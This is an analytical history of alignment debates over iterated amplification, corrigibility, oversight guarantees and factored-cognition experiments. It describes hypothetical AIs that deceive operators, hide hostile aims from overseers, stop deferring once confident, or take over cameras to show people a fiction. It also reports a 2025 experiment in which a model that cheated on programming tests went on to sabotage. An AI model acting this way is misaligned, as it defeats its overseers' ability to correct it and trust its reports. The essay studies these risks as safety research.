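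Yudkowsky thought Christiano needed a complicated recursive method to work after about six months of stabilizing, without using much more computing power than careless rivals. In a world where that was possible, he wrote, generative adversarial networks would have worked the first time anyone tried them. These networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, were notoriously hard to train. Christiano replied that, by their inventor Ian Goodfellow's account, they had worked on the night he thought of them. He added that he didn't need success on the first try, because researchers could fail many times in advance on small systems that couldn't do much harm.

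He also said that a model didn't need to match people's intentions in every detail. It only had to never fail catastrophically, meaning in a way that nobody can recover from, even in the laboratory. Developers can leave a very wide margin around such failures, so they don't need to know exactly where the failures begin.

One commenter thought this wouldn't work for an assistant with an important job. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, nobody can treat "avoiding catastrophe" as a small, separate part of its work, because it is the whole job. Having copies vote on each small decision wouldn't help much either, since they are likely to err together. The objection shows that the wide margin protects people less as they give the model more to do, but not that the model would cause a catastrophe deliberately, which was Christiano's main concern.

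### Does deference come naturally?

Christiano hoped that corrigibility would stop small faults from building up over the rounds. Zhu describes corrigibility as something close to alignment together with extreme caution about being aligned. A corrigible assistant asks its overseer when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of.

Zhu gives a reason to expect this caution to grow. Someone who is very careful about how things can go wrong wants to learn of more ways they can, and so becomes more careful. Christiano thought that corrigibility has a wide "basin of attraction", a region from which later rounds of training would pull a model towards the centre. If the first useful assistant departs from perfect corrigibility by 1% and each round halves the fault, it falls to about 0.001% after ten rounds. If each round instead increases the fault by half, it reaches about 58%. Nobody had measured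 whether the fault would shrink or grow. The main open problems Zhu lists for the scheme include proving that the basin exists and that trained systems would land and stay in it.

Yudkowsky accepted that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than all of human values. But he thought it would be very hard to teach by labelled examples, because deference is an "unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". He compared deference to the belief that 51 is a prime number. He thought there was probably a fairly simple description of a superintelligence that firmly believes this, acts on it even at a loss, and is otherwise sane. But 51 is 3 × 17, so almost everything else the system learned about arithmetic would conflict with the belief. Training it on examples of what people think would follow if 51 were prime would probably not produce a belief that survived as the system became smarter.

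He thought deference was under similar pressure, because most ways of thinking lead a mind to act on its own conclusions. He imagined people trained from childhood to obey aliens who eat babies. An ordinary person might keep obeying, but a vastly more intelligent one, who understood the aliens exactly and could rewrite their own mind, would probably reason their way to a different conclusion. With some reluctance, he also compared this to someone raised to defer to the Bible, whose way of forming beliefs would eventually break down if their intelligence kept growing.

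Yudkowsky also raised the problem Arbital calls fully updated deference. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley had proposed building AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are, which gives it a reason to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic version of MIRI's objection, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

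An AI's reason to defer can disappear as it becomes more confident. Suppose it is considering a plan worth 10 if the operator wants it and −10 if not, and asking first subtracts 0.5. If the AI thinks the operator is 60% likely to want the plan, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5, because the operator will stop a bad plan, so the AI asks. Once it is 99% sure, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking only 9.4. This is harmless if the AI is right. But if its makers left the true answer out of the possibilities it considers, it can become 99% sure of something false and stop asking just when people most need it to ask.

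The calculation doesn't quite describe Christiano's assistant, which would ask because it wants its operators to stay in control, as well as because their answers are informative. The comparison with 51 also assumes that deference conflicts with something else in the mind, as a belief that 51 is prime conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. A wish to help people and leave them in charge creates no such conflict unless the mind also wants something else, as the person who serves the baby-eaters does. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore much stronger if training produces a model that has its own goals and learns to defer on top of them than if it mainly produces a wish to help.

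Readers later noticed that the two men meant somewhat different things by "corrigibility." One reader thought accepting shutdown was its least natural part, and found it much more plausible that a model could learn to keep its operators informed and act on their preferences. Another suspected that corrigibility might be definable in a short sentence, but only in a vocabulary for describing goals that nobody had yet worked out.

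Another commenter under the FAQ thought that many models would seem corrigible until they were able to turn on their operators, and that few would be truly corrigible. An overseer who examined only a model's explanations of its actions would miss the difference. Christiano replied that the overseer would also examine the actions themselves, test the model's behaviour in hypothetical situations, and possibly use the model's internal state directly. The dispute about corrigibility therefore depends largely on what the overseer can see.

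### Checking one thought at a time

Yudkowsky's remaining objection in the comment was to the inspection itself. He understood Christiano to want people, and later groups of models, to examine each step of an AI's reasoning and decide whether it looked intelligent, corrigible and aligned. He wrote that anyone who could check single steps for properties that add up to an intelligent and aligned whole would already have solved alignment, and could use the same knowledge to build an aligned system directly.

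Christiano agreed that such an inspector would have solved alignment, but he disagreed that the inspector could build a good AI directly, because knowing which steps are safe doesn't tell anyone which are effective. If one safe step in 1,000 makes progress on a problem that needs three such steps in a row, a builder who could recognize only safety, and so chose safe steps at random, would succeed once in a billion attempts. Gradient descent is good at finding effective steps but doesn't check whether they are safe, which the inspector can do.

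This answers the charge of circularity, but Yudkowsky had a second argument. He thought that people are intelligent partly because of processes they can't put into words, and that someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it isn't fully intelligent. An inspector would therefore have to judge steps like "play many games and develop a feel for good positions", and it's far from obvious that a person could look at such a step and tell whether it was corrigible.

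Christiano thought this part of the comment rested on a misreading. He didn't expect anyone to approve every thought. He hoped that if a model had learned how to cause a catastrophe, the group could get it to explain how a particular action would cause one, without using many more resources. He acknowledged that this involved several hard steps, especially interpreting a model's complicated picture of the world to justify calling an action catastrophic. Zhu describes making arbitrary machine reasoning understandable to people as a major open problem, and the one Christiano was working on most.

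### Wei Dai's third guarantee

In the comments under the FAQ, Wei Dai found a more precise gap in the induction. Christiano had hoped to carry two guarantees from round to round. The performance guarantee is that an assistant does well on average at the tasks it receives. The control guarantee is that it never, on any input, works against its operators. Even if the amplified group satisfies both, training a new model to replace it may introduce a hidden hostile aim, which the group has to notice. The performance guarantee doesn't ensure this, because a group can do well on average and still miss an obscure kind of hostility. The control guarantee doesn't ensure it either, because it covers only the group's own conduct, not its ability to detect hostility in the new model.

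So Dai proposed a third guarantee. The group must be able to detect any violation of the control guarantee in the kinds of model that training will produce. It must also be able to detect any violation of the third guarantee itself, because the new model will help to inspect its successor. If the new model meets the control guarantee but inspects poorly, the guarantees fail one round later.

Christiano answered that detection could be one of the tasks that the performance guarantee covers. About half the group's work would be to search for inputs on which the current model behaves malignly. If each search fails 10% of the time, a tenth of the searches are wasted, but this doesn't mean that the model misbehaves on a tenth of its inputs. If a flaw existed and the searches failed independently, ten searches would all miss it only once in ten billion times.

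Dai pointed out that the failures might not be independent. The group could perform well on every model it might have faced except the one that training actually produced, in which case it would fail every time. Christiano replied that the average is taken over the tasks the group actually gets. Half of those tasks concern the current model, so a group that kept failing on it would have poor average performance.

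The current model keeps changing, however, so Christiano relied on a type of result from online learning theory. It limits a learner's "regret", the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule it could have learned, over any sequence of tasks. If total regret can't exceed 1,000 over 100,000 tasks, the learner does at most one percentage point worse than that rule on average. Dai observed that the limit doesn't determine when the mistakes happen, so a learner with no regret so far could give 1,000 wrong verdicts in a row. Christiano accepted this and said the group would then need 1,001 checks to be sure of one good result, which would still be a tiny part of the training.

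That reply requires knowing the limit, and Christiano had said earlier in the thread that nobody knows it. The group would also learn the true quality of only a random sample of its decisions. By Christiano's account, checking a fraction x of them multiplies the possible regret by 1/x, so a group that checked one decision in a hundred would have to allow for 100,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. Dai also asked what it meant to show that the model was benign at "most" steps of training. If that meant 99% of them, a run with several hundred steps would probably include some malign models, and by Christiano's definition a single unrecoverable failure in the laboratory is a catastrophe.

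Christiano didn't expect his approach to fail because of learning theory. He was more concerned with setting up the search for malign behaviour so that it wasn't too hard, and he said the scheme would fail anyway if the group couldn't do that search. Dai's guarantee is therefore a requirement of the scheme, and Christiano met it by assuming that the search would be manageable. His reply removes the need for an overseer that never errs, but the overseer must still be able to recognize hostility when it looks in the right place.

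### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Christiano gave Dai $5,000, half the prize money, for an argument about how difficult it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces. The argument applies to low-bandwidth oversight, in which each worker sees only a fragment of the problem. An assistant trained on such fragments can't learn a person's values. It is supposed to learn corrigibility from H, keep it through many rounds of amplification, and eventually become able to learn what its user values.

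But corrigibility as people practise it may also depend on seeing the whole situation. Someone who notices that they are pressuring a friend into a decision relies on the tone of the conversation, what the friend said an hour ago, and years of experience with being pressured. None of this fits into a message of a dozen letters. Larger messages let the worker use that experience, but they also make it possible to exploit the worker with a carefully written message. Christiano's own list of possible failures included abilities that are too big to learn safely from a person and that nobody can safely break into smaller parts.

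Langlois won his $3,000 for arguing that small messages might not provide security either. A system of workers who pass messages can probably carry out any computation, even if no worker can be manipulated. An attacker might then choose an input that makes the system as a whole run the attacker's program. Hackers do something similar when they can't insert their own code into a program but can make it run fragments of its existing code in an order they choose. William Saunders, who won the remaining $2,000 for a separate post, added that workers who see little will find it harder to notice such an input, so the security gained by limiting each worker may be lost in the system as a whole.

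### Universality

In 2019 Christiano tried to make the overseer's task precise with universality, the requirement that the amplified group be better informed than any particular simpler computation, especially the model being trained. Zhu had used the word in the FAQ to mean that a reasoner can reach any conclusion if it thinks for long enough.

A network doesn't normally state its beliefs, so someone has to attribute beliefs to it based on how it works. The group is "better informed" about a question if a person who heard its answer, along with every belief one could reasonably attribute to the network, would still accept the group's answer. If the group calls Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program harmless, and the person would change their mind on hearing the model's beliefs about the phone signals, the group is not universal with respect to that model. The word "simpler" is there because no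 group can be expected to know everything that a larger mind knows. This matches the requirement that each new model be weaker than the group that trains it.

Universality would provide a good part of Dai's third guarantee. A model that plans to deceive its overseer must in some sense know that an action is deceptive, and a universal overseer would know it too. But a model may not know how it would behave in a situation it has never considered, so the overseer has no such knowledge to find. Christiano needed his work on worst-case failures to handle such cases.

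This reduction is an improvement on "the new model is aligned". It concerns what a group can know, not what anyone wants, and a critic can try to refute it with a single example of something a simple computation knows and the group can't discover. Yudkowsky had in effect already offered one, the feel for a good position in Go. Zhu's FAQ reports a partial answer from Christiano, that at some point the group may have to rely on the statistical regularity that X tends to lead to Y without being able to break it down further. This is reasonable when the group can check how often the regularity holds. But the regularity doesn't explain why Y follows X, and the group needs that explanation to tell an honest move from one with a hidden purpose.

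### How the deference of language models bears on this

In 2018, neither side had a general assistant that followed instructions to examine. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a critic of MIRI argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that its behaviour should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. It usually did what users meant, even when they worded requests loosely, and gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good. The critic recalled that MIRI had treated specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right. By the critic's account, MIRI's researchers replied that they had always thought the main difficulty was getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's behaviour showed only that it understood them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match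 people in science generally.

This evidence supports half of Christiano's view. He wrote that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they don't want it to kill them, and models acquired much more than that while still fairly weak. The evidence also weakens Dai's argument in practice, because developers trained these models on whole conversations and documents, which do show what manipulation looks like. But that leaves the models exposed to malicious inputs, the danger that small messages were meant to prevent.

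*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more ambitious argument. It grants that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but argues that because models now learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, those concepts are more likely to end up organizing their motives. Natural selection could never have pointed human desires directly at genetic fitness in this way. If the argument is right, Yudkowsky's remark that people didn't end up deferring to natural selection loses much of its force. His conclusion becomes less likely but is still possible, since training can attach a model's motives to some other concept.

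Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating in programming tests is less favourable to Christiano. He holds that a small departure from corrigibility should tend to shrink, but the model that learned to cheat also engaged in sabotage and other misconduct. This is roughly what one would expect on Yudkowsky's view of deference, in which good behaviour gives way as soon as training rewards something else. Yet most of the broader misconduct went away when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deference is as unstable as a false belief about 51.

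The experiment put steady pressure on the model to cheat, whereas Christiano's claim concerns a model that helps train its successor and would prefer the successor to be more corrigible. Researchers could test that claim more directly by giving a model a small, known fault of this kind, letting groups of its copies oversee the training of the next model, and measuring whether the fault is smaller after several rounds.

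## 2017 to 2022: Which research should come first?

Christiano accepted most of the difficulties that Yudkowsky raised in 2018, and neither claimed to know how to align a powerful AI. But Christiano thought researchers should work directly on the gaps in schemes like amplification, while Yudkowsky and MIRI thought they should first work out what good reasoning is.

In 2017, Jessica Taylor described this disagreement as whether to align "messy" AI, such as whatever gradient descent happens to produce, or to develop "principled" AI from theories like Bayesian probability, which describes how an ideal reasoner changes its beliefs in response to evidence. She used "MIRI" to mean the views that Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein largely shared. MIRI would allow messy parts inside a principled system only if the designers severely limited what those parts could do.

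### Taylor's list of intuitions

Taylor wrote down eighteen intuitions behind the two programmes. She expected people to agree more easily on how compelling an intuition is than on which research to do.

Christiano and MIRI agreed about how dangerous a carelessly built AI would be because they shared four of these beliefs. A highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its goal, a very capable system will by default gather resources and deceive its operators. If it maximizes a measure that looks sensible, the result will usually be strange and bad. Patching one such failure tends to leave the underlying problem in place.

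MIRI's programme was also based on the belief that a confusing subject often becomes clear once someone works out what algorithm would produce the confusion. Taylor's example was free will, which she thought the philosopher Daniel Dennett had explained in this way. Researchers who skip this step stop noticing their confusion without resolving it. For instance, a developer can train a network to predict whether unproved mathematical statements are true. Even if the predictions are accurate, the developer still won't know how confident anyone ought to be in a statement they haven't proved.

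Minimax, a method for playing games, is an example of what MIRI hoped to find for intelligence in general. Suppose a program can make move A, after which its opponent can leave it 3 points ahead or 5 behind, or move B, after which its opponent can leave it 1 point ahead or level. Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worse for the program, so it values A at −5 and B at 0, and plays B. The choice is easy to understand because a sensible person would make it for the same reason. A network trained on many games may also play B, but its designers can't give that explanation. MIRI thought designers without such an explanation had little reason to believe that their AI was aligned.

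Christiano's programme started from his experience that almost every technical problem either has a solution or is impossible for a reason someone can state. Taylor gave an example from statistics. If two models agree on every daytime photograph but disagree on photographs taken at night, no number of daytime photographs will show which model is right, so a researcher can stop looking for a general guarantee and ask what extra information would help. Taylor noted that NP-complete problems, the hardest in a class of computer science problems, are an exception, because nobody has found fast methods for them or proved that none exist. But researchers who show that a new problem is at least as hard as these still know where to stop.

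If alignment is like this, a researcher should propose a complete solution, look for the reason it fails, and repeat. Taylor thought a clear obstruction would also be valuable. It would show researchers which easier version of the problem to attempt, and it might convince developers that they had to coordinate because aligned AI couldn't compete on its own.

Christiano also wanted a general method for turning any AI capability into an equally powerful aligned one, partly for a practical reason. Safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers, so they're unlikely to invent a better kind of AI themselves and should expect to use whatever works best. If a system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well, for example, they should try to build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason.

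He also thought an AI could help people with their ordinary, near-term aims without anyone settling what an ideal agent is. MIRI worried that these "narrow" aims were vague, and that making them precise would bring back questions about ideal decisions. Taylor expected narrow aims to avoid those questions, though she thought the details might be very messy.

The two programmes agreed most about problems where feedback takes a lot of work to get. Taylor called a task a learning problem if someone could score the AI's answer with less than about two weeks of work. Many important tasks can't be scored that easily, yet people have found rules of reasoning that work beyond the cases they can check. Astronomers, for example, can make predictions about galaxies nobody will visit. A brute-force search might find an agent that uses such rules, but it might find one with its own aims. Christiano mostly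 agreed with MIRI about this problem and favoured work on agent foundations to solve it. Taylor hoped that MIRI-style research might find a sound but impossibly slow algorithm and that something like amplification could then distill it into a fast model.

She found all eighteen intuitions at least somewhat compelling. If Christiano's approach was doomed, she thought, it was probably because finding one good AI system is far easier than turning every possible unaligned system into a competitive aligned one. This is a real weakness in asking for a general method, which has to work on whatever system it is given. Christiano's answer is that competition will determine which systems get built anyway, so researchers won't be free to choose one that is easy to align.

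### Wei Dai's two axes

Wei Dai commented that he was more pessimistic than both MIRI and Christiano about how much help people need before they can work out what they really value. Dai thought MIRI expected people to need a lot of help, which would be hard but possible to provide. Christiano had moved from a 2012 plan that put a person in a safe simulated environment to plans in which people deal with possibly manipulative messages from superintelligent AI systems under time pressure. Dai argued that when people can't check their ideas by experiment or proof, their opinions tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. He expected it to take decades to understand how philosophical progress works, even after someone found a promising approach.

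Another participant tested this with a plan in which an AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. Dai objected that rival AI systems would try to send the people manipulative messages. He added that an AI can copy itself and check the copies against one another, but people can't. A defender of the plan replied that the AI only had to understand what "secure" means, a much smaller task than solving philosophy. The defender argued that the people in the box could solve philosophy later, and that even one person thinking for a day would make some progress.

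Dai doubted that everything could wait. Suppose two AI systems with 50 units of resources each agree to merge and flip a coin for control of the total, with 99 units going to the winner and 1 to the loser. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity loses nothing on average. But if the other values them logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same, the coin flip is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 10 units, since √(99 × 1) ≈ 10. An AI that accepts the wrong kind of bargain could lose most of what its makers care about before they finish thinking. His opponent thought simple bargains would capture most of the available value and saw bargaining as a separate problem from controlling AI.

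Dai also disagreed about whether aligned AI could be as efficient as unaligned AI. Christiano aimed to match unaligned systems that use the same techniques, while MIRI aimed to beat them. Dai thought that aligning AI with complicated human values would always make it harder to design, maintain and secure, because an AI with a person or a process for learning values at its core has more parts for an attacker to exploit.

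Dai also doubted that the search for obstructions would produce much. He thought efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody is likely to prove that they can't. They may take longer to build, for many small reasons, and a proof that one approach fails would leave almost every other design possible. He saw this as a reason to pursue ways of reducing the danger that didn't depend on solving alignment in time. A commenter, apparently Soares, agreed in a late reply. He wanted to build the least powerful AI that could stabilize the world and then take a long time to decide what to do with the future.

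### How the 2018 critique ended

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to research priorities at the end of the 2018 critique. Yudkowsky thought the circularity he saw in amplification was a fundamental problem, but not an embarrassing one for a researcher to have. He couldn't name any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. He thought a sane researcher should have ideas that address some problems and be clear about which big ones remain unsolved. He considered an idea that directly addressed even one difficulty a large and unusual accomplishment, and this was why he wanted people to fund Christiano.

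Christiano was less generous about MIRI's work. He thought the difficulties with amplification, such as inner optimizers in systems about as intelligent as their overseers, would affect any other approach too. MIRI's research on ideal decision-making and uncertainty about mathematics wouldn't make them much easier, so to him it looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expected it to help a little, but to avoid the difficulties only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which he considered a very serious handicap. He wasn't sure whether trying to beat Google to powerful AI without large-scale machine learning was more promising than trying to settle the most famous open problem in computer science.

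Christiano's argument is strongest if powerful AI comes from large-scale machine learning, as the most capable systems since then have. MIRI's best reply is that theoretical understanding can change what people try to build. Someone trying to fly by strapping on feathers would see research on the theory of flight as procrastination. But this reply works only if researchers develop the theory before somebody builds dangerous AI.

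### Small errors under strong search

Shortly after that exchange, in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant of MIRI gave a reason for wanting mathematical precision in alignment. He began with a puzzle that doesn't need such precision. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved whether any number larger than 1 does so in all of bases 2 through 6.

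A mathematician would call the question open, but a scientist would say that there is no such number. Take the numbers with k digits in base 6, all of them 0s and 1s. There are at most 2ᵏ of them. Each has about 1.11k digits in base 5, and if those digits behave as though they were random, each has a 2 in 5 chance of being a 0 or a 1. The expected number of successes is about

2ᵏ × (2/5)^(1.11k) ≈ 0.72ᵏ

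People have checked every number up to 2,000 digits, and the chance of a success beyond that is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Garrabrant would much rather stake the world on the scientist's answer than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

Garrabrant thought AI alignment was different because a search selects for extremes. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. (His figure of 0.006% is the chance of being more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) But the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds 4, so someone who ignored that possibility because it is rare for a single number would be wrong nearly every time.

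A search can also turn a tiny error in its target into a completely different result. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will be near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. Changing the target to 0.501 reverses those odds. With a million numbers, some will lie within about a millionth of each end. Since 1 is 0.501 away from a target of 0.499 and 0 is only 0.499 away, the number kept will almost certainly be near 1. If the target is 0.501, it will almost certainly be near 0.

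This is a reason to take less comfort in Christiano's claim that imperfect copies are safe as long as they do no harmful optimization. If something does start to search hard, previously harmless errors may determine the outcome. Neither of Garrabrant's examples requires an adversary. But they don't show that amplification requires a hard search, and Christiano aimed to improve capability without one.

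Garrabrant added that alignment also needs scientists and that certainty was an impossibly high standard. He wanted the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. One reviewer liked the models but thought the puzzle worked against him, since a bet as safe as the one on the missing number would be very good to find in alignment. In a later discussion of the same idea, a reader accepted that the argument applied to a mind vastly smarter than people but noted that people keep one another in check without understanding how brains work. The reader suggested that people might be able to preserve that situation step by step as AI systems improved. This is the hope behind amplification, and Garrabrant's examples give some reason to look for the step at which the search becomes strong enough for small errors to matter.

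### Christiano's failure story for amplification

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. In *AMA*, an online question session that spring, he wrote that he had left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. By then much of his work was theoretical, as MIRI's was, so the disagreement wasn't simply between theory and experiment.

Paul Christiano explained his approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He would propose a training method that could compete with careless ones, then look for a plausible story in which it produced such an AI. If he found one, he rejected the method, however unlikely the story was. This standard is demanding, but finding one way a method could fail is often much faster than measuring how it usually behaves. It also lets researchers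 work on simple, extreme cases without knowing what future AI will look like.

In the story that defeated iterated amplification, an AI learns from a large number of videos. Gradient descent tries many possible models of the physical world and keeps one that can predict both what cameras will record and what happens off-screen, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are worth a lot of money, and nothing else can supply them. But finding the model took far more work than the AI can do while answering a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights. An overseer therefore can't break the search into pieces and give them to assistants.

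If the developers refuse to use the model, they lose to competitors who use it. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which hidden computers take over the cameras and show people a pleasing fiction. The amplified group can't learn what happens off screen, so it can't tell that the plan is bad. In 2018 Christiano granted that a skill learned from large amounts of data might not break into small questions, but he hoped the group could relearn it. In this story, the relearning is also too large to break into small questions. He thought the same failure affected AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and other schemes that use assistants to help people evaluate outcomes.

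Christiano then considered searching only for models that people could understand with the help of trusted assistants. This approach might fail if an AI predicted everything from individual atoms, because people couldn't find the things they cared about in its description. He noticed that no AI could actually do this, since a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But an AI could still use concepts that were alien to people, which would cause the same problem.

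He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell such a story. Otherwise he expected to identify simple cases in which misalignment seemed inevitable. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to pursue theory and experiments at the same time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted this research method and acknowledges that the method may miss solutions that depend on how real machine-learning models happen to be structured.

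This is the method Taylor described in 2017, and it produced what she hoped for, a clear statement of how amplification might fail. That statement is also a concession to the critics from the scheme's inventor. But it concerns knowledge that people can't reach, and it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim that a useful first assistant must already be dangerous.

### Soares and the "hard bits"

Soares thought that nearly everybody was working on the wrong problems. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that the hardest difficulties are more technical than moral, because getting a very capable AI to aim at anything in particular is harder than deciding what it should aim at. He expected a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities would rapidly begin to extend to new kinds of task but its good behaviour would not. He thought human abilities grew this way when knowledge began to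 accumulate in culture and books instead of genes.

Soares (2022) then went through about a dozen proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on 12 July. He wrote imaginary conversations with the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. Iterated amplification has no entry. The closest entry is on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano turned to after iterated amplification. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI that predicts what cameras will show. The AI may "know" that someone has tampered with the cameras, and the task is to train a second part of the system, a reporter, to tell people what the AI knows. Soares had an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt argue for this work because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it.

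Soares raised two objections. First, if the AI gained new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, developers might not be able to correct it through training. Second, the AI's concepts might suddenly become too strange for the reporter to follow. Similarly, a scientist who had decoded the vision of every earlier mammal might still be unable to read abstract mathematics in a human brain. If the reporter did keep up, it would have to go through the same sudden change, and something would have to keep it honest.

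Both objections would also apply to amplification. A model that improved greatly between two rounds could become more capable than the group overseeing it, even if every earlier round had worked perfectly.

Soares also answered an unnamed person who suggested that an AI might fall into a wide basin around deferring to its operators, much as Christiano hoped. He agreed that deference is a simpler target than all of human values. But he thought "Maybe it's easy" wasn't a solution, because researchers would still need to know how to point the AI at deference and keep it pointed there as its abilities grew.

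Christiano replied that he found the sharp left turn too vague to be useful. He had considered several ways an AI might improve other than through gradient descent, such as searching for good ideas internally or reasoning about how to think better. He saw real problems in some of these but none that defeated his approach. He argued that an AI that was aligned so far would try to keep its new ways of thinking aligned, just as people try to solve the problems their inventions create. He asked Soares for a concrete case in which this would fail. One researcher on the project also objected that they had never expected to catch deception simply by asking the AI, because the AI might not know it was being deceptive.

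John Wentworth thought this demand for concrete cases might assume away the main difficulty. If the hard part is finding the right way to state the problem, someone who works only on problems they can already state will miss it. Christiano answered that he wanted examples of where a difficulty would appear and how it would defeat a particular plan, not formalized problems. Another commenter noticed that each side accused the other of vagueness. Christiano wanted concrete problems from Soares and Yudkowsky, who wanted concrete solutions from him.

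Soares admitted that his side's preferred work was slow. Some MIRI-supported researchers were studying poorly understood features of minds, which he considered the right target. But he expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He hoped more people would join them and thought the most likely failure was "death by problem not assailed".

### What evidence could decide

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thinks his schemes obscure the core difficulty of alignment, while he isn't convinced that a deep core difficulty exists. Researchers can look for a single difficulty that defeats unrelated schemes by asking whether the failure stories for those schemes have the same cause. Christiano said in 2022 that he would accept the sharp left turn as an explanation if a pattern of failures pointed to it, but that existing schemes failed for more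 basic reasons. His camera story applies to several schemes, which favours MIRI somewhat, though it describes a different difficulty from the one Soares had in mind.

Developers can study how much of an AI's ability comes from training that overseers can inspect, and how much from what it works out while running. They can measure how fast a model improves within a long task, without any change to its weights, and whether that improvement grows smoothly from one model to the next. A commenter asked Soares whether smooth growth would change his mind. Smooth growth would support Christiano's reliance on small steps, but it wouldn't show that good behaviour kept pace with ability.

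Christiano and Soares also disagree about how much warning there will be. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study cheating for reward in small models in advance, and had a better than even chance of studying deceptive models too. Soares complained that people expected to change their minds when alignment proved mysteriously hard in language models, whereas he didn't expect much more evidence before the turn. Anthropic's 2025 cheating experiment supports Christiano's claim about cheating, since it gave researchers an example to practise on and some of their repairs worked. Soares doubts that such repairs will hold in much more capable systems.

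Dai's question about lost efficiency may be the easiest to answer by measurement. Researchers can compare the efficiency of an aligned system with that of one built without regard for alignment at each level of capability and see whether the gap grows.

### What became of the two programmes

ARC planned to keep working on theoretical problems of this kind until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out. Christiano still focused on aligning machine learning systems, but he no longer expected amplification alone to be enough.

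MIRI changed course more sharply. Its *April 2024 Newsletter*, the first since July 2022, announced that broad public communication and policy change had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon became chief executive, and Soares became president. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a comment on a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a technical governance team.

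In 2017, Taylor hoped that a clear obstruction to competitive alignment would persuade developers to coordinate. MIRI later began to campaign for a halt without such an obstruction, largely because of its judgment about how much time was left.

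## 2018 to 2026: Tests of dividing hard thinking into small pieces

Yudkowsky doubted that workers who live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimization, and Christiano proposed to settle the question by experiment. The first tests used people, but most since 2025 have used language models, which are faster and cheaper.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, ran the early experiments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person can look things up and do sums but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The paper then supposes that the person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, and that each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. Two levels of copies make up to 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a year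 for one full-time employee. Ought wanted to know which questions this arrangement still could not answer.

Ought became interested in dividing hard thinking into small pieces because of amplification. To train a model to think well, developers need examples of people thinking, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit steps on small tasks. The pieces also have to be self-contained, so that someone working on one piece of a physics problem doesn't need to know that the problem is about physics.

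From September to November 2018, Ought tried this with programmers, using an idea from Buck Shlegeris. Goldhaber and Evans describe the experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The first player worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. A new player then took over the notes and code, and so on until somebody found the right answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

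The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. A lone programmer who took 90 minutes per problem could finish 32 in that time. But the comparison is rough, because the volunteers divided their time among many problems. They averaged about seven turns per problem, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and thought that practised players might do better.

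The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made real progress but never found a one-line bug that gave one digit the wrong starting value, because a player couldn't learn enough about the program in ten minutes to find it. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. Some chains went smoothly, including one in which three players in a row built on one another's work and reached the answer.

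One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it could take a whole ten-minute turn. The player did best when somebody had left a task that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. Players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts of them, and some spent their turns tidying up.

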